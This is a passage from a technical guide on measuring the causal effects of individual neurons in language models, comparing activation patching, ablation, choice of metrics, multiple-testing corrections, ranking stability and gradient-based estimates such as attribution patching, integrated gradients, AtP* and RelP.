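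The wording of the prompts matters too. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied circuits, small parts of a model that reproduce a behaviour by themselves, which they describe by the connections between components, called edges. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped a lot within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. In one case, a circuit promoted plural verbs in one sentence, but patching it in another sentence made the model favour singular verbs.

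If a neuron's effect varies between templates, averaging over them hides the variation. A neuron with an effect of 0.2 in half the templates and none in the rest gets the same score, 0.1, as a neuron with an effect of 0.1 in every template.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found a weaker dependence on wording. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. When they paraphrased the prompts, the index averaged 0.80, where 1 would mean identical circuits. The two results are compatible because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, where Wu and colleagues saw the split between templates. Reporting scores separately for each template requires no extra runs.

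### Token positions

In models like GPT-2, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The two runs are therefore identical before the edited word, and every neuron there scores zero. In *The nurse said that*, this leaves three positions where a neuron can have a nonzero score (*nurse*, *said* and *that*), so there are 110,592 scores to compute for GPT-2 small.

Patching one position at a time shows where in the sentence a neuron matters. A neuron with an effect at *nurse* may help recognise the profession, whereas one with an effect at *that* acts closer to where the model chooses the pronoun. Patching all positions at once needs a third as many runs in this example, but if a neuron raises the metric at *nurse* and lowers it at *that*, the combined score may be near zero.

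Ban and colleagues patched all positions at once because it took less computation. They had first tried patching only a special token that classifiers often use to represent the whole sentence, with mixed results. Their models can draw information from later words as well as earlier ones, so an edit can change activations anywhere in the sentence.

Position-by-position patching requires corresponding words in the two prompts to occupy the same positions. If one profession is two tokens in the model's vocabulary and the other is one, every later word shifts by one position. The experimenter then has to match the positions by hand or, more simply, drop the pair.

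### Replacement values

The definition of the indirect effect uses the neuron's value on the counterfactual prompt. Many studies use a different value, usually zero or the neuron's mean over a dataset, so they measure a different quantity.

Setting an MLP neuron to zero removes everything it adds to the residual stream. Zero is a normal activation for a neuron that is inactive on most text, because GeLU maps strongly negative inputs to almost zero. But zeroing a neuron whose activation is usually far from zero gives later blocks a residual stream unlike those they received in training.

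Setting a neuron to its mean keeps its usual contribution and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. But the mean can be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half the prompts and at 2 on the other half has a mean of 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make this point about attention heads, and add that a mean doesn't come from a second prompt. Without one, there is no restoring run to compare with the inserting run.

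Noise can also replace the counterfactual prompt. In causal tracing, the experimenter adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, then restores activations from the clean run. This avoids writing a second prompt, but the experimenter has to choose how much noise to add. Méloux and colleagues tried nine amplitudes between 0.01 and 5 on GPT-2 small and found that the circuit changed with the amplitude. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2.

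They also compared replacement values in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using a gradient-based method. For subject–verb agreement, the mean and the counterfactual value gave nearly the same circuit. The two circuits had 24 and 25 edges, and the reported overlap of 0.96 implies that they shared 24. For completing a range of years, the mean gave 28 edges and the counterfactual value gave 16. The overlap of 0.571 implies that all 16 were among the 28. Using a separate mean for each token position changed the circuit more, giving 33 edges, of which only 14 were among the 28.

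### When patching and ablation disagree

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation depend on different quantities. Suppose that the metric is a sum of the neuron's contribution and a term for everything else:

$$m(x) = g(x) + \beta\,n(x),$$

where $n(x)$ is the neuron's activation, $\beta$ is how much each unit of activation adds to the metric, and $g(x)$ doesn't depend on the neuron. Inserting the counterfactual value changes the metric by

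$$\beta\,\big[n(x') - n(x)\big],$$

and setting the neuron to zero changes it by

$$-\beta\,n(x).$$

The patching effect depends on the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, while the ablation effect depends only on its activation on the original prompt. Neither effect bounds the other. They differ by $\beta\,n(x')$, so if $\beta$ is nonzero, they are equal only when the neuron's activation on the counterfactual prompt is zero.

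With $\beta = 1$, three neurons could score as follows:

| Neuron | $n(x)$ | $n(x')$ | Mean | Effect of inserting $n(x')$ | Effect of setting to zero | Effect of setting to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Active on the original prompt | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −2 | −2 | −1.9 |
| Active on the counterfactual prompt | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | +2 | 0 | +0.1 |

The always-active neuron would rank joint first if neurons were set to zero and last if they were patched. The reverse is true of the neuron that is active only on the counterfactual prompt.

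The two methods can also disagree about whether a neuron changes the model's decision. Khemais constructs an example that works with two or more components. With two neurons $a$ and $b$, let the metric be $a + b$, and let both neurons be at $-0.5$ on the original prompt and at 1 on the counterfactual prompt. The metric is $-1$ on the original prompt, so the model prefers *she*. Patching in the counterfactual value of either neuron gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the model switches to *he*, which suggests that each neuron can decide the outcome by itself. Ablating either neuron by setting it to zero gives $-0.5$, and the model still prefers *she*, which suggests that neither neuron is needed for that preference.

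The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, but it assumes that a neuron's effect is a fixed multiple of its activation. This assumption fits well for a neuron in the last layer at the last token position, apart from the final normalisation step. It does not hold for earlier neurons, because later blocks respond to the change. Khemais's ablations edit the model's weights instead of its activations, but for a single component the two methods give identical results.

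In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais tested the prediction on attention heads and MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five instances of the task with the repeated name. Patching and ablation disagreed in the predicted way on most instances, but the disagreement was weak or absent on at least one. Five instances are too few to tell how common the disagreement is, and the experiment did not test single neurons.

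### Estimating the effect without artificial runs

Even when a replacement value comes from a real prompt, the patched run combines it with activations from another prompt. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) proposed an estimator of the AIE that uses only unpatched runs, in order to find which MLP blocks are responsible for toxic replies.

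The indirect effect requires the expected toxicity $y$ of the reply to prompt $x$ if the unit responded as it does to $x'$. Patching creates that situation. Fotouhi and colleagues instead reweight replies that the model actually gave. If we leave out the adjustment for topic and apply Bayes' rule to their formula, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(n \mid x')}{f(n \mid x)}\;y \;\middle|\; x\right],$$

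where $f(n \mid x)$ is the probability density of activation $n$ given prompt $x$. Replies count for more when the unit's activation is more typical of $x'$ than of $x$. The AIE then averages the resulting indirect effect over pairs of real prompts.

The method requires that each prompt be able to produce a range of activations, but a model is deterministic, so the unit has only one activation for a given prompt. There is usually no overlap between the activations that $x$ and $x'$ produce, and the weights become extreme. Fotouhi and colleagues reduce this problem by compressing the prompts and the activations to 25 numbers each, which makes different prompts look more alike. They also clip the highest and lowest 5% of the terms in the average. The estimate avoids artificial activations, but it depends on the compression and the clipping.

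Arbitrary pairs of real prompts also differ in several respects, including topic, which stays roughly constant when only one word changes. Some topics attract more toxic replies than others, so a unit that merely responds to the topic may appear to cause toxicity. Fotouhi and colleagues therefore sorted the prompts into three topic clusters and adjusted the weights for these clusters.

They applied the method to the language models Bloomz (1.7 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion). GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of the replies from Bloomz and 5.2% of those from Phi-3-mini as toxic. Adjusting for topic spread the estimated effect over more MLP blocks, especially in Bloomz. They compared the adjusted estimator only with the unadjusted one, so the result doesn't show whether patching would have given a different answer. They call the experiments preliminary, and hadn't yet checked whether disabling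 the blocks they identified reduces toxicity.

### Probability, ratio or logit difference

The same intervention can look large on one metric and small on another. Suppose that patching a neuron raises the logit of *he* by 0.1 and leaves all other logits alone. After *The nurse said that*, the probability of *he* rises from 3.1% to 3.4%. After *The man said that*, it rises from 31.5% to 33.7%. The effect on probability is about seven times as large for the second prompt, although the logit difference rises by 0.1 in both.

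A small probability also can't fall far. In the nurse sentence, *he* has a probability of 3.1%, so a neuron that suppresses *he* can't lower its probability by more than 3.1 percentage points. Experimenters who measure effects as changes in probability can therefore miss neurons that suppress a word.

The lopsided scale of the probability ratio affects averages. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another. Its average effect on the logit difference is zero. The ratio changes by +172% on the first prompt and −63% on the second, an average of +54%, so an experimenter using the ratio would report that the neuron favours *he*.

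Expressing each effect as a share of the total effect can also distort the average. If the total effect for one pair is 0.01, a neuron with an indirect effect of 0.05 accounts for 500% of it, and that pair can dominate the average. Wu and colleagues saw this with faithfulness, which also has the total effect in its denominator. For one agreement prompt, a circuit with 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, but when they added more edges, the error rose to about 80. They traced such extreme values mostly to prompts with a total effect near zero. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect, rather than averaging the shares, avoids most of this distortion.

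The logit difference has no lower bound and involves no division. Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommended it over probability after comparing patching methods, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also favour it as a default. One weakness is that an increase may mean either that *he* became more likely or that *she* became less likely, so it helps to record both logits.

The logit difference is also awkward when many answers are correct. Wu and colleagues describe a version for subject–verb agreement that adds up the logits of all singular verbs and subtracts those of all plural verbs, which gives a very rare verb as much influence as a common one. Adding up probabilities avoids this problem. Méloux and colleagues use a difference in probability for completing years, where any sufficiently late year is correct, and the logit difference for their other two tasks.

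Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole distribution over next words has changed. It detects changes that a comparison of two words misses. But the divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether a neuron pushes the model towards *he* or *she*. Wu and colleagues also had numerical problems with it.

### How large a score can arise by chance

An AIE computed from $N$ pairs is an estimate of the average over all prompts of the same kind. If the effects on individual pairs have standard deviation $s$ and the pairs are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

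$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 100 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. Halving it takes four times as many pairs.

Ban and colleagues' total effects varied between prompts, with standard deviations from 0.5 to 1.3 in log odds across six models and 164 pairs. For DeBERTa-xlarge, the mean was 0.351 with a standard error of 0.04, which is clearly above zero. For DeBERTa-base, the mean was 0.040 with a standard error of 0.085, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effects of a single neuron are usually smaller than the total effect and vary less. The thresholds calculated below are proportional to the standard deviation, so if it is 0.05 instead of 0.5, every threshold is ten times lower.

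A score of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05 is very strong evidence of a positive average effect if the neuron was chosen in advance, but very weak evidence if it was picked for having the highest score among the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small. Suppose that every neuron has an average effect of exactly zero, but raises the metric on some prompts and lowers it on others. (A neuron with no influence on any prompt would score zero every time, because the model is deterministic.) If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error of 0.05 for every neuron, each estimate has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of being above 0.2. We should therefore expect about one of the 36,864 neurons to score that high by chance.

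The simplest correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, a neuron in GPT-2 small would have to score at least 4.8 standard errors from zero, or 0.24 in this example. The errors are not independent, because all the scores come from the same prompts and many neurons respond to similar things. This usually makes the largest score that arises by chance somewhat smaller, but false positives may come in groups.

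Neurons whose effects have the largest standard deviations are the most likely to reach the top of the ranking by luck. Ranking by the mean divided by its standard error guards against this, though it can put a tiny but consistent effect above a large but variable one.

Selection also exaggerates real effects. Many neurons with a true AIE of 0.1 will score somewhat above or below it, and those that reach the top of the list will mostly have scored above it. Their published scores will therefore be too high.

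### Confirming the top neurons on new pairs

Measuring the top neurons again on new pairs deals with both problems. Suppose the experimenter tests the ten highest-ranked neurons on 100 pairs not used in the ranking. This takes only 1,000 patched runs per token position. A neuron that reached the top by luck should score near zero, give or take 0.05. A neuron with a real effect should score close to the true size of that effect. With only ten tests, a score of 0.14 meets the 5% standard that previously required 0.24.

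The new pairs have to differ from the old ones in whatever the neuron's effect depends on. Researchers often generate prompts by putting a list of nouns into a list of templates, and 100 prompts may contain only ten professions. If a neuron's effect depends on the profession and not on the template, the prompts give only ten independent values, and the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.16$ instead of 0.05. New templates with the same ten professions would repeat the same errors. It is safer to reserve some professions and some templates for the confirmation.

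The same caution applies to groups of neurons. Ban and colleagues, for example, picked the 1% of hidden-state coordinates with the highest individual effects in each layer, then measured the effect of patching them together. If the same pairs are used for both steps, the chance variation that helped some coordinates get selected also inflates the group's score.

### How stable rankings are in practice

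Researchers can test stability directly by repeating the whole analysis on resampled prompts. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all.

Méloux and colleagues computed exact indirect effects for edges in GPT-2 small. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean, so with 100 prompts the standard error would be about 5% of the mean. When they estimated the effects with gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

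Méloux and colleagues then used a gradient-based method to find circuits in 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of model and task. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two circuits from different resamples had a Jaccard index of 0.56, the same as two lists of 100 neurons that share 72. The circuits in the two Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 small. Some of this instability comes from the gradient method, since Wu and colleagues found circuits that were as stable or more stable by changing the scoring rule. Some of it comes from the cutoff, because edges that score close to it easily move in or out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index gives these borderline edges as much weight as the strongest ones, so the strongest edges may still form a stable core.

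*RACE* (2026) introduces a method for estimating what it calls functional consistency, and tests whether rankings of MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B are stable. It ranks the neurons using different numbers of programming problems from a set of 378, and compares the top 1% in each layer with the top 1% found using all 378.

| Problems used | Jaccard index with the full ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.71 |
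| 100 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.89 |
| 300 | 0.92 |

Two random selections of 1% would have an index of about 0.005, so even ten problems give agreement far above chance. But the full set contains every smaller set, which pushes the index towards 1 as the smaller sets grow. Two separate sets of 100 problems would probably agree less than the 0.82 in the table. Indirect effects may also behave differently from these scores.

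Researchers have not agreed on how stable a ranking should be. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which selects neurons with a probe, treats an index below 0.7 over at least five resamples as a warning sign. Passing either test shows only that the ranking doesn't depend much on the particular prompts in the sample. A neuron that has the same activation on both prompts of every pair will score zero in every resample, even if the behaviour depends on it.

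## Estimating the effect of every neuron with gradients

Exact patching takes one forward pass (a run of the model from prompt to logits) for each neuron, token position and prompt pair. Scoring the 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 small at one position on 100 prompt pairs takes about 3.7 million passes. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), so the same measurement takes almost 46 million passes, each much slower than a pass through GPT-2 small.

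*Weight Patching* (2026) intervenes on weights instead of activations but has the same problem of scale. On three consumer graphics cards, computing exact scores for individual neurons took between 10⁵ and 10⁶ seconds, or roughly one to twelve days, while a gradient-based estimate took a few seconds to a few tens of seconds.

### A straight-line estimate

Attribution patching is the simplest of these estimates. Neel Nanda described it in *Attribution Patching* (2023). Treat the output metric as a function of one neuron's activation on the original prompt, and let $\delta = n(x') - n(x)$ be the change that the patch would make. A Taylor expansion around the neuron's original activation gives

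$$m(x;\,n\leftarrow n(x')) = m(x) + \delta\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial n} + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial n^2} + \dots$$

Attribution patching keeps the first-order term and drops the rest:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{insert}}(n) \approx \big[n(x') - n(x)\big]\;\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}.$$

If a neuron's activation is 0.5 on the original prompt and 2.0 on the counterfactual prompt, and the gradient is 0.04, the estimated effect is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.04 = 0.06. The mean of these effects over prompt pairs estimates the neuron's AIE.

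Three passes per pair supply everything in this formula:

1. A forward pass on the counterfactual prompt gives $n(x')$ for every neuron.
2. A forward pass on the original prompt gives $n(x)$ for every neuron.
3. A backward pass on the original prompt gives $\partial m/\partial n$ for every neuron.

The third step saves computation because one backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron at every token position. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, starts at the output metric and applies the chain rule one layer at a time towards the input. By the time it reaches a neuron in layer 1, it has already computed the gradients for all the later activations. For 100 pairs, the whole calculation takes 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes, however many neurons the model has.

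Taking the gradient on the counterfactual prompt instead, and reversing the sign of $\delta$, estimates the restoring form. This needs only one more backward pass per pair, so it is worth computing both. In the OR and AND models from earlier, the two estimates match the exact inserting and restoring effects, so any disagreement between them comes from the difference between the two forms and not from the approximation. Attribution patching's errors come from curvature between the neuron's old value and its new one.

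### When the gradient is zero but the effect is not

Suppose that the metric depends on one neuron as

$$m = 2\min(1,\,a),$$

and that $a$ is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The metric falls from 2 to 0, so the true effect is −2. But at $a = 3$ the function is flat, because a small change to $a$ leaves the minimum at 1. The gradient is 0, and attribution patching gives an effect of −3 × 0 = 0.

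The neuron is saturated, so losing two thirds of its activation would change nothing, but losing all of it would remove the whole behaviour. The gradient at its current activation is zero, so the estimate misses this effect. Missing an effect is the worst kind of error for a screening method, because the neuron drops to the bottom of the ranking and nobody looks at it again.

Taking the gradient at a different point can improve the estimate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates the effect of patching whole hidden states with gradients taken halfway between the original and counterfactual values, and finds that the estimates are close to the exact effect at the position where the model gives its answer. A midpoint gradient accounts for the second-order term that attribution patching drops. It doesn't correct the estimate for the saturated neuron, because the function is still flat at the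 midpoint, 1.5.

### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient over the whole path from the old value to the new one:

$$\mathrm{IG}(n) = \delta\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\,n(x)+t\delta}\,dt.$$

In the example, the gradient is 0 while $a$ falls from 3 to 1 and 2 while it falls from 1 to 0. The average gradient is 2/3, and multiplying it by the change in $a$, −3, gives the true effect, −2. When only one neuron moves, the integral always equals the exact change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

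A computer has to approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. If we use ten equally spaced points, $a$ = 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3.0, the gradient is 2 at three of them, so the average gradient is 0.6 and the estimate is −1.8. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass.

Running integrated gradients separately for each neuron would be pointless, since its ten forward and ten backward passes take more compute than the single forward pass of an exact patch. It saves time only if many neurons move along the path together and share the passes, but then the scores no longer measure the effect of patching one neuron alone. In the OR model, $m = 2\min(1,a+b)+c$, suppose all three neurons slide from 1 to 0 at the same rate. The gradient for $a$ is 0 during the first half of the path and 2 during the second, so $a$ gets a score of −1, but its exact inserting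 effect is 0. In the AND model, $m = 2ab + c$, the score for $a$ is again −1, but its exact inserting effect is −2.

In both models, $a$, $b$ and $c$ each score −1, so the scores add up to the total effect of −3. This property is called completeness, and it appeals to researchers who want to divide the total among the neurons. The shared path achieves it by splitting the interaction between $a$ and $b$ equally, but the resulting scores for $a$ and $b$ are wrong as estimates of what happens when either neuron changes alone.

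Arora and colleagues list three versions of integrated gradients for internal activations. In one, the path runs directly from the activations on one prompt to those on the other. In the other two, the path runs between the prompts' input token vectors, and the activations are recomputed at each step. The first of these two, *conductance*, multiplies the gradient at each step by the neuron's change in that step and adds up the results. The second, *IG-inputs*, averages the gradient over the path and multiplies it by the neuron's total change. Suppose a neuron falls from 2 to 0 entirely within the first half of the path, and its gradient is 1 in that half and 0 in the second. Conductance gives −2 and IG-inputs gives −1. Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled of the three, but recent benchmarks don't use it.

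### AtP\*: saturated attention and cancelling routes

*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) looked for components that attribution patching misses in practice and traced the worst false negatives to two causes.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Suppose there are two positions and the first has a weight of 0.999, which corresponds to a score difference of about 6.9. A patch that lowers this difference by 10 reduces the weight to about 0.04. But the gradient of the weight with respect to the difference is initially 0.999 × 0.001, so a linear estimate gives a fall of only about 0.01.

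AtP\* corrects this for queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. It recalculates the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This adds little computation because it involves one attention head rather than the whole model. AtP\* doesn't apply this correction to MLP neurons, so if a neuron matters because it redirects a saturated head several layers later, the gradient will still understate its effect.

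The second cause is cancellation. A neuron can raise the metric through one route and lower it through another, for instance by writing directly towards *he* while also activating a later block that suppresses *he*. If the true contributions are +1.0 and −0.7, the neuron's effect is +0.3. If the straight-line estimate gets the first route right but puts the second at −1.0, the estimated total is 0, which is a 100% error, and the neuron drops out of the ranking.

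The correction for this, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time stopping the gradient from flowing through that layer's blocks. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the −1.0, the neuron's estimate is +1.0, so the average can't be zero. GradDrop does apply to MLP neurons, but the extra backward passes take more compute. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the score no longer estimates the AIE, though it is still useful for deciding which neurons to patch.

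Kramár and colleagues also propose a way to check for components the method still misses. After patching the highest-ranked components exactly, the experimenter patches large random subsets of the rest. If a component with a large effect remains, subsets that contain it should tend to change the metric more than subsets that don't. If enough random subsets show no such difference, the experimenter can limit the probability that a large effect was missed. The argument is weaker when components interact, because a component's effect when patched with hundreds of others may differ from its effect when patched alone.

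They tested these methods on the Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters. For each method, they measured how many forward passes it took to find the components with the largest true effects by going down the ranking and patching each component exactly. For both MLP neurons and attention components, plain attribution patching did better than the alternatives that didn't use gradients, such as patching random subsets or splitting the model into ever smaller groups, and AtP\* improved on plain attribution patching.

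### RelP: freezing the nonlinear parts

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but changes how the backward pass computes the gradient. The name is short for relevance patching, and the new backward-pass rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining which inputs a neural network relied on. Arora and colleagues developed the method at the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons.

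The forward pass doesn't change. During the backward pass, RelP treats some quantities as constants at the values they took in the forward pass:

| Operation | Formula | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i \,/\, \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | hold the denominator constant |
| Activation function (SiLU) | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | hold the gate $\sigma(x)$ constant |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk}\,v_k$ | hold the attention weights $A_{qk}$ constant |
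| Product in a gated MLP | $u\,v$ | halve the gradient to each factor |

The normalisation rule is needed because normalisation removes scale. Doubling the whole input leaves the output almost unchanged, so the gradient in the direction of the input is close to zero. Multiplying the input by the gradient and summing would therefore give almost nothing, even when the input matters. The rule avoids this by holding the denominator constant, so that normalisation just multiplies the input by a fixed number.

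The rule for activation functions handles saturation. In the example with $\min(1,a)$, it would treat the function as $a$ times the ratio $\min(1,a)/a$, with the ratio fixed at its current value of 1/3. The slope becomes 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so a single backward pass gives the correct answer of −3 × 2/3 = −2. The rule is exact here because the neuron falls all the way to zero. If $a$ fell only from 3 to 2, the metric wouldn't change, but RelP would estimate a change of −2/3.

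| Method | Passes per prompt pair to score all neurons | $a$ falls from 3 to 0 | $a$ falls from 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | one forward pass per neuron and position | −2 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | two forward, one backward | 0 | 0 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | two forward, one backward per layer | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | about ten forward and ten backward | −1.8 | 0 |
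| RelP | two forward, one backward | −2 | −0.67 |

Halving the gradients through a product preserves completeness. If $u = 3$ and $v = 2$, the product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 3 × 2 for $u$ and 2 × 3 for $v$, which add up to 12, and halving both brings the sum back to 6. But if a patch sets $u$ to 0 and leaves $v$ alone, the product drops by 6, while the half rule gives a drop of only 3. As with the shared path in integrated gradients, a rule that divides the total fairly can give the wrong effect for a single change.

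Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 prompts of the task with the repeated name. These are the Pearson correlations with exact patching for the outputs of MLP blocks:

| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

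RelP's improvement over attribution patching is large for GPT-2, but in GPT-2 small a good part of the gap comes from the first MLP block, where attribution patching is known to fail. The methods were much closer for the outputs of attention blocks, and in GPT-2 small attribution patching was slightly ahead (0.979 against 0.962 for RelP). RelP's correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

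These figures are for whole MLP blocks, not single neurons. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so a method that estimated every effect at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

The experiments behind the table did not freeze the attention weights, but Arora and colleagues do. With these weights frozen, RelP can't detect a neuron that works by changing where a later head attends. How much of the effect this misses depends on the model and the behaviour. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching whole hidden states kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so most of the effect in that setting did not depend on changes in those weights.

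### How accurate the estimates are for single neurons

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, mostly for attention heads. For the five components with the largest exact effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of exact effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

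To reduce the error, they add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. For the name task in GPT-2, this cut the error from 18% to 12%, and applying the correction in five small steps cut it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, a single large step overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Like attribution patching, the correction fails on the saturated neuron because the slope and curvature are both zero at $a = 3$.

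On factual questions, the error stayed large after every correction. In Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching had an error of 52%, integrated gradients 40.6% and the five-step correction 40.7%. The last two methods add up the gradient in different ways but agree closely, so they have probably converged, and a converged integral should equal the exact effect. The remaining error may therefore come from some other difference between the estimates and the exact measurements rather than curvature.

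The correction also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes for each component they correct, whereas patching the component exactly takes one forward pass. They save compute by correcting only components with suspect estimates, which they identify by comparing the size of the second-order term with that of the first-order estimate. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, this test flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of its flags were false positives.

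For MLP neurons, the second-order correction reduced the error by 56–67% for values read before the neuron's nonlinearity, but only by 2–7% for values read after it. Zhang and Wang take this as a sign that the metric responds almost linearly to a neuron's activation after the nonlinearity. If so, attribution patching should work well for MLP neurons in the sense used here. However, a small gain could also mean that the remaining errors aren't second-order.

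This result sits awkwardly with their main claim, that the errors come from the rest of the network and not from the component's own nonlinearity. If $h = f(z)$ is the activation after the nonlinearity $f$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{dm}{dh}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2m}{dh^2}\,f'(z)^2.$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity, and it disappears when we patch $h$ instead of $z$. If the correction makes little difference when we patch $h$, the first term probably mattered a good deal. Their test of the local explanation used $f''(z)$ without the factor $dm/dh$, so it would have done badly even if that explanation were right.

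Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They computed exact effects for MLP neurons in three layers each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They then counted how many neurons had to be patched exactly, starting with those that attribution patching ranks highest, before the summed error fell to 1% of the summed effects. In Gemma, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the count was 32 for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for the name task and 5,664 for factual completion. Attribution patching is therefore close to exact for Gemma's neurons on subject–verb agreement, but on factual completion its errors extend far down the ranking.

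On a single prompt, many of these errors had the same sign, so Zhang and colleagues use a sample of them to correct the estimates for neurons they haven't patched. They allow 256 exact patches per layer. They use some on a pilot sample drawn evenly from all levels of the ranking, then add the median error in that sample to the estimate of every unpatched neuron. They use the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. This left 11–26% less error than using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates, and the final error was between about 0.6% and 1.3% in all nine combinations of model and task.

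The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the highest-ranked neurons instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of the nine cases.

Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest exact effects, so the plain approach was good enough for identifying the top of the ranking. The shared correction mainly improves the thousands of small estimates, which matters when adding up effects over a layer.

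Zhang and colleagues found that the error for a given attention head tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. The standard error of an AIE from attribution patching therefore doesn't include this error. On factual completion, they measured the error on some prompts and subtracted it from the average on others, which reduced the error of the averages by 75–79%. The same procedure increased the error by 52% for the name task in one of the two models, where the sample of measured errors was probably biased.

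The accuracy of attribution patching also varies between architectures. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects for whole layers in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect when the experimenters changed the direction in the instruction, but the exact effect for that change was negative.

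### Choosing a method and checking the top neurons

RelP appears to perform best on current benchmarks. Arora and colleagues report that it outperformed the other attribution methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing ways to find circuits. In their own tests on subject–verb agreement, it also found more faithful sets of neurons than integrated gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten. They helped develop RelP, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

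Circuit benchmarks measure how well a method chooses components that work together, rather than how accurately it estimates the effect of each one alone. In Zhang and Wang's comparison, for example, GIM, a gradient method built to find faithful circuits, estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They left out AtP\* and RelP because those methods work at a different level of detail. Attribution patching followed by exact patches is still the best-supported way to estimate the AIE of individual neurons.

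Exact patching is practical once the list of neurons is short. Patching the top 100 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 new pairs takes 10,000 forward passes at one position, instead of 46 million for the whole model. These patches measure the AIE directly, whereas the gradient estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Using new pairs also guards against sampling error.

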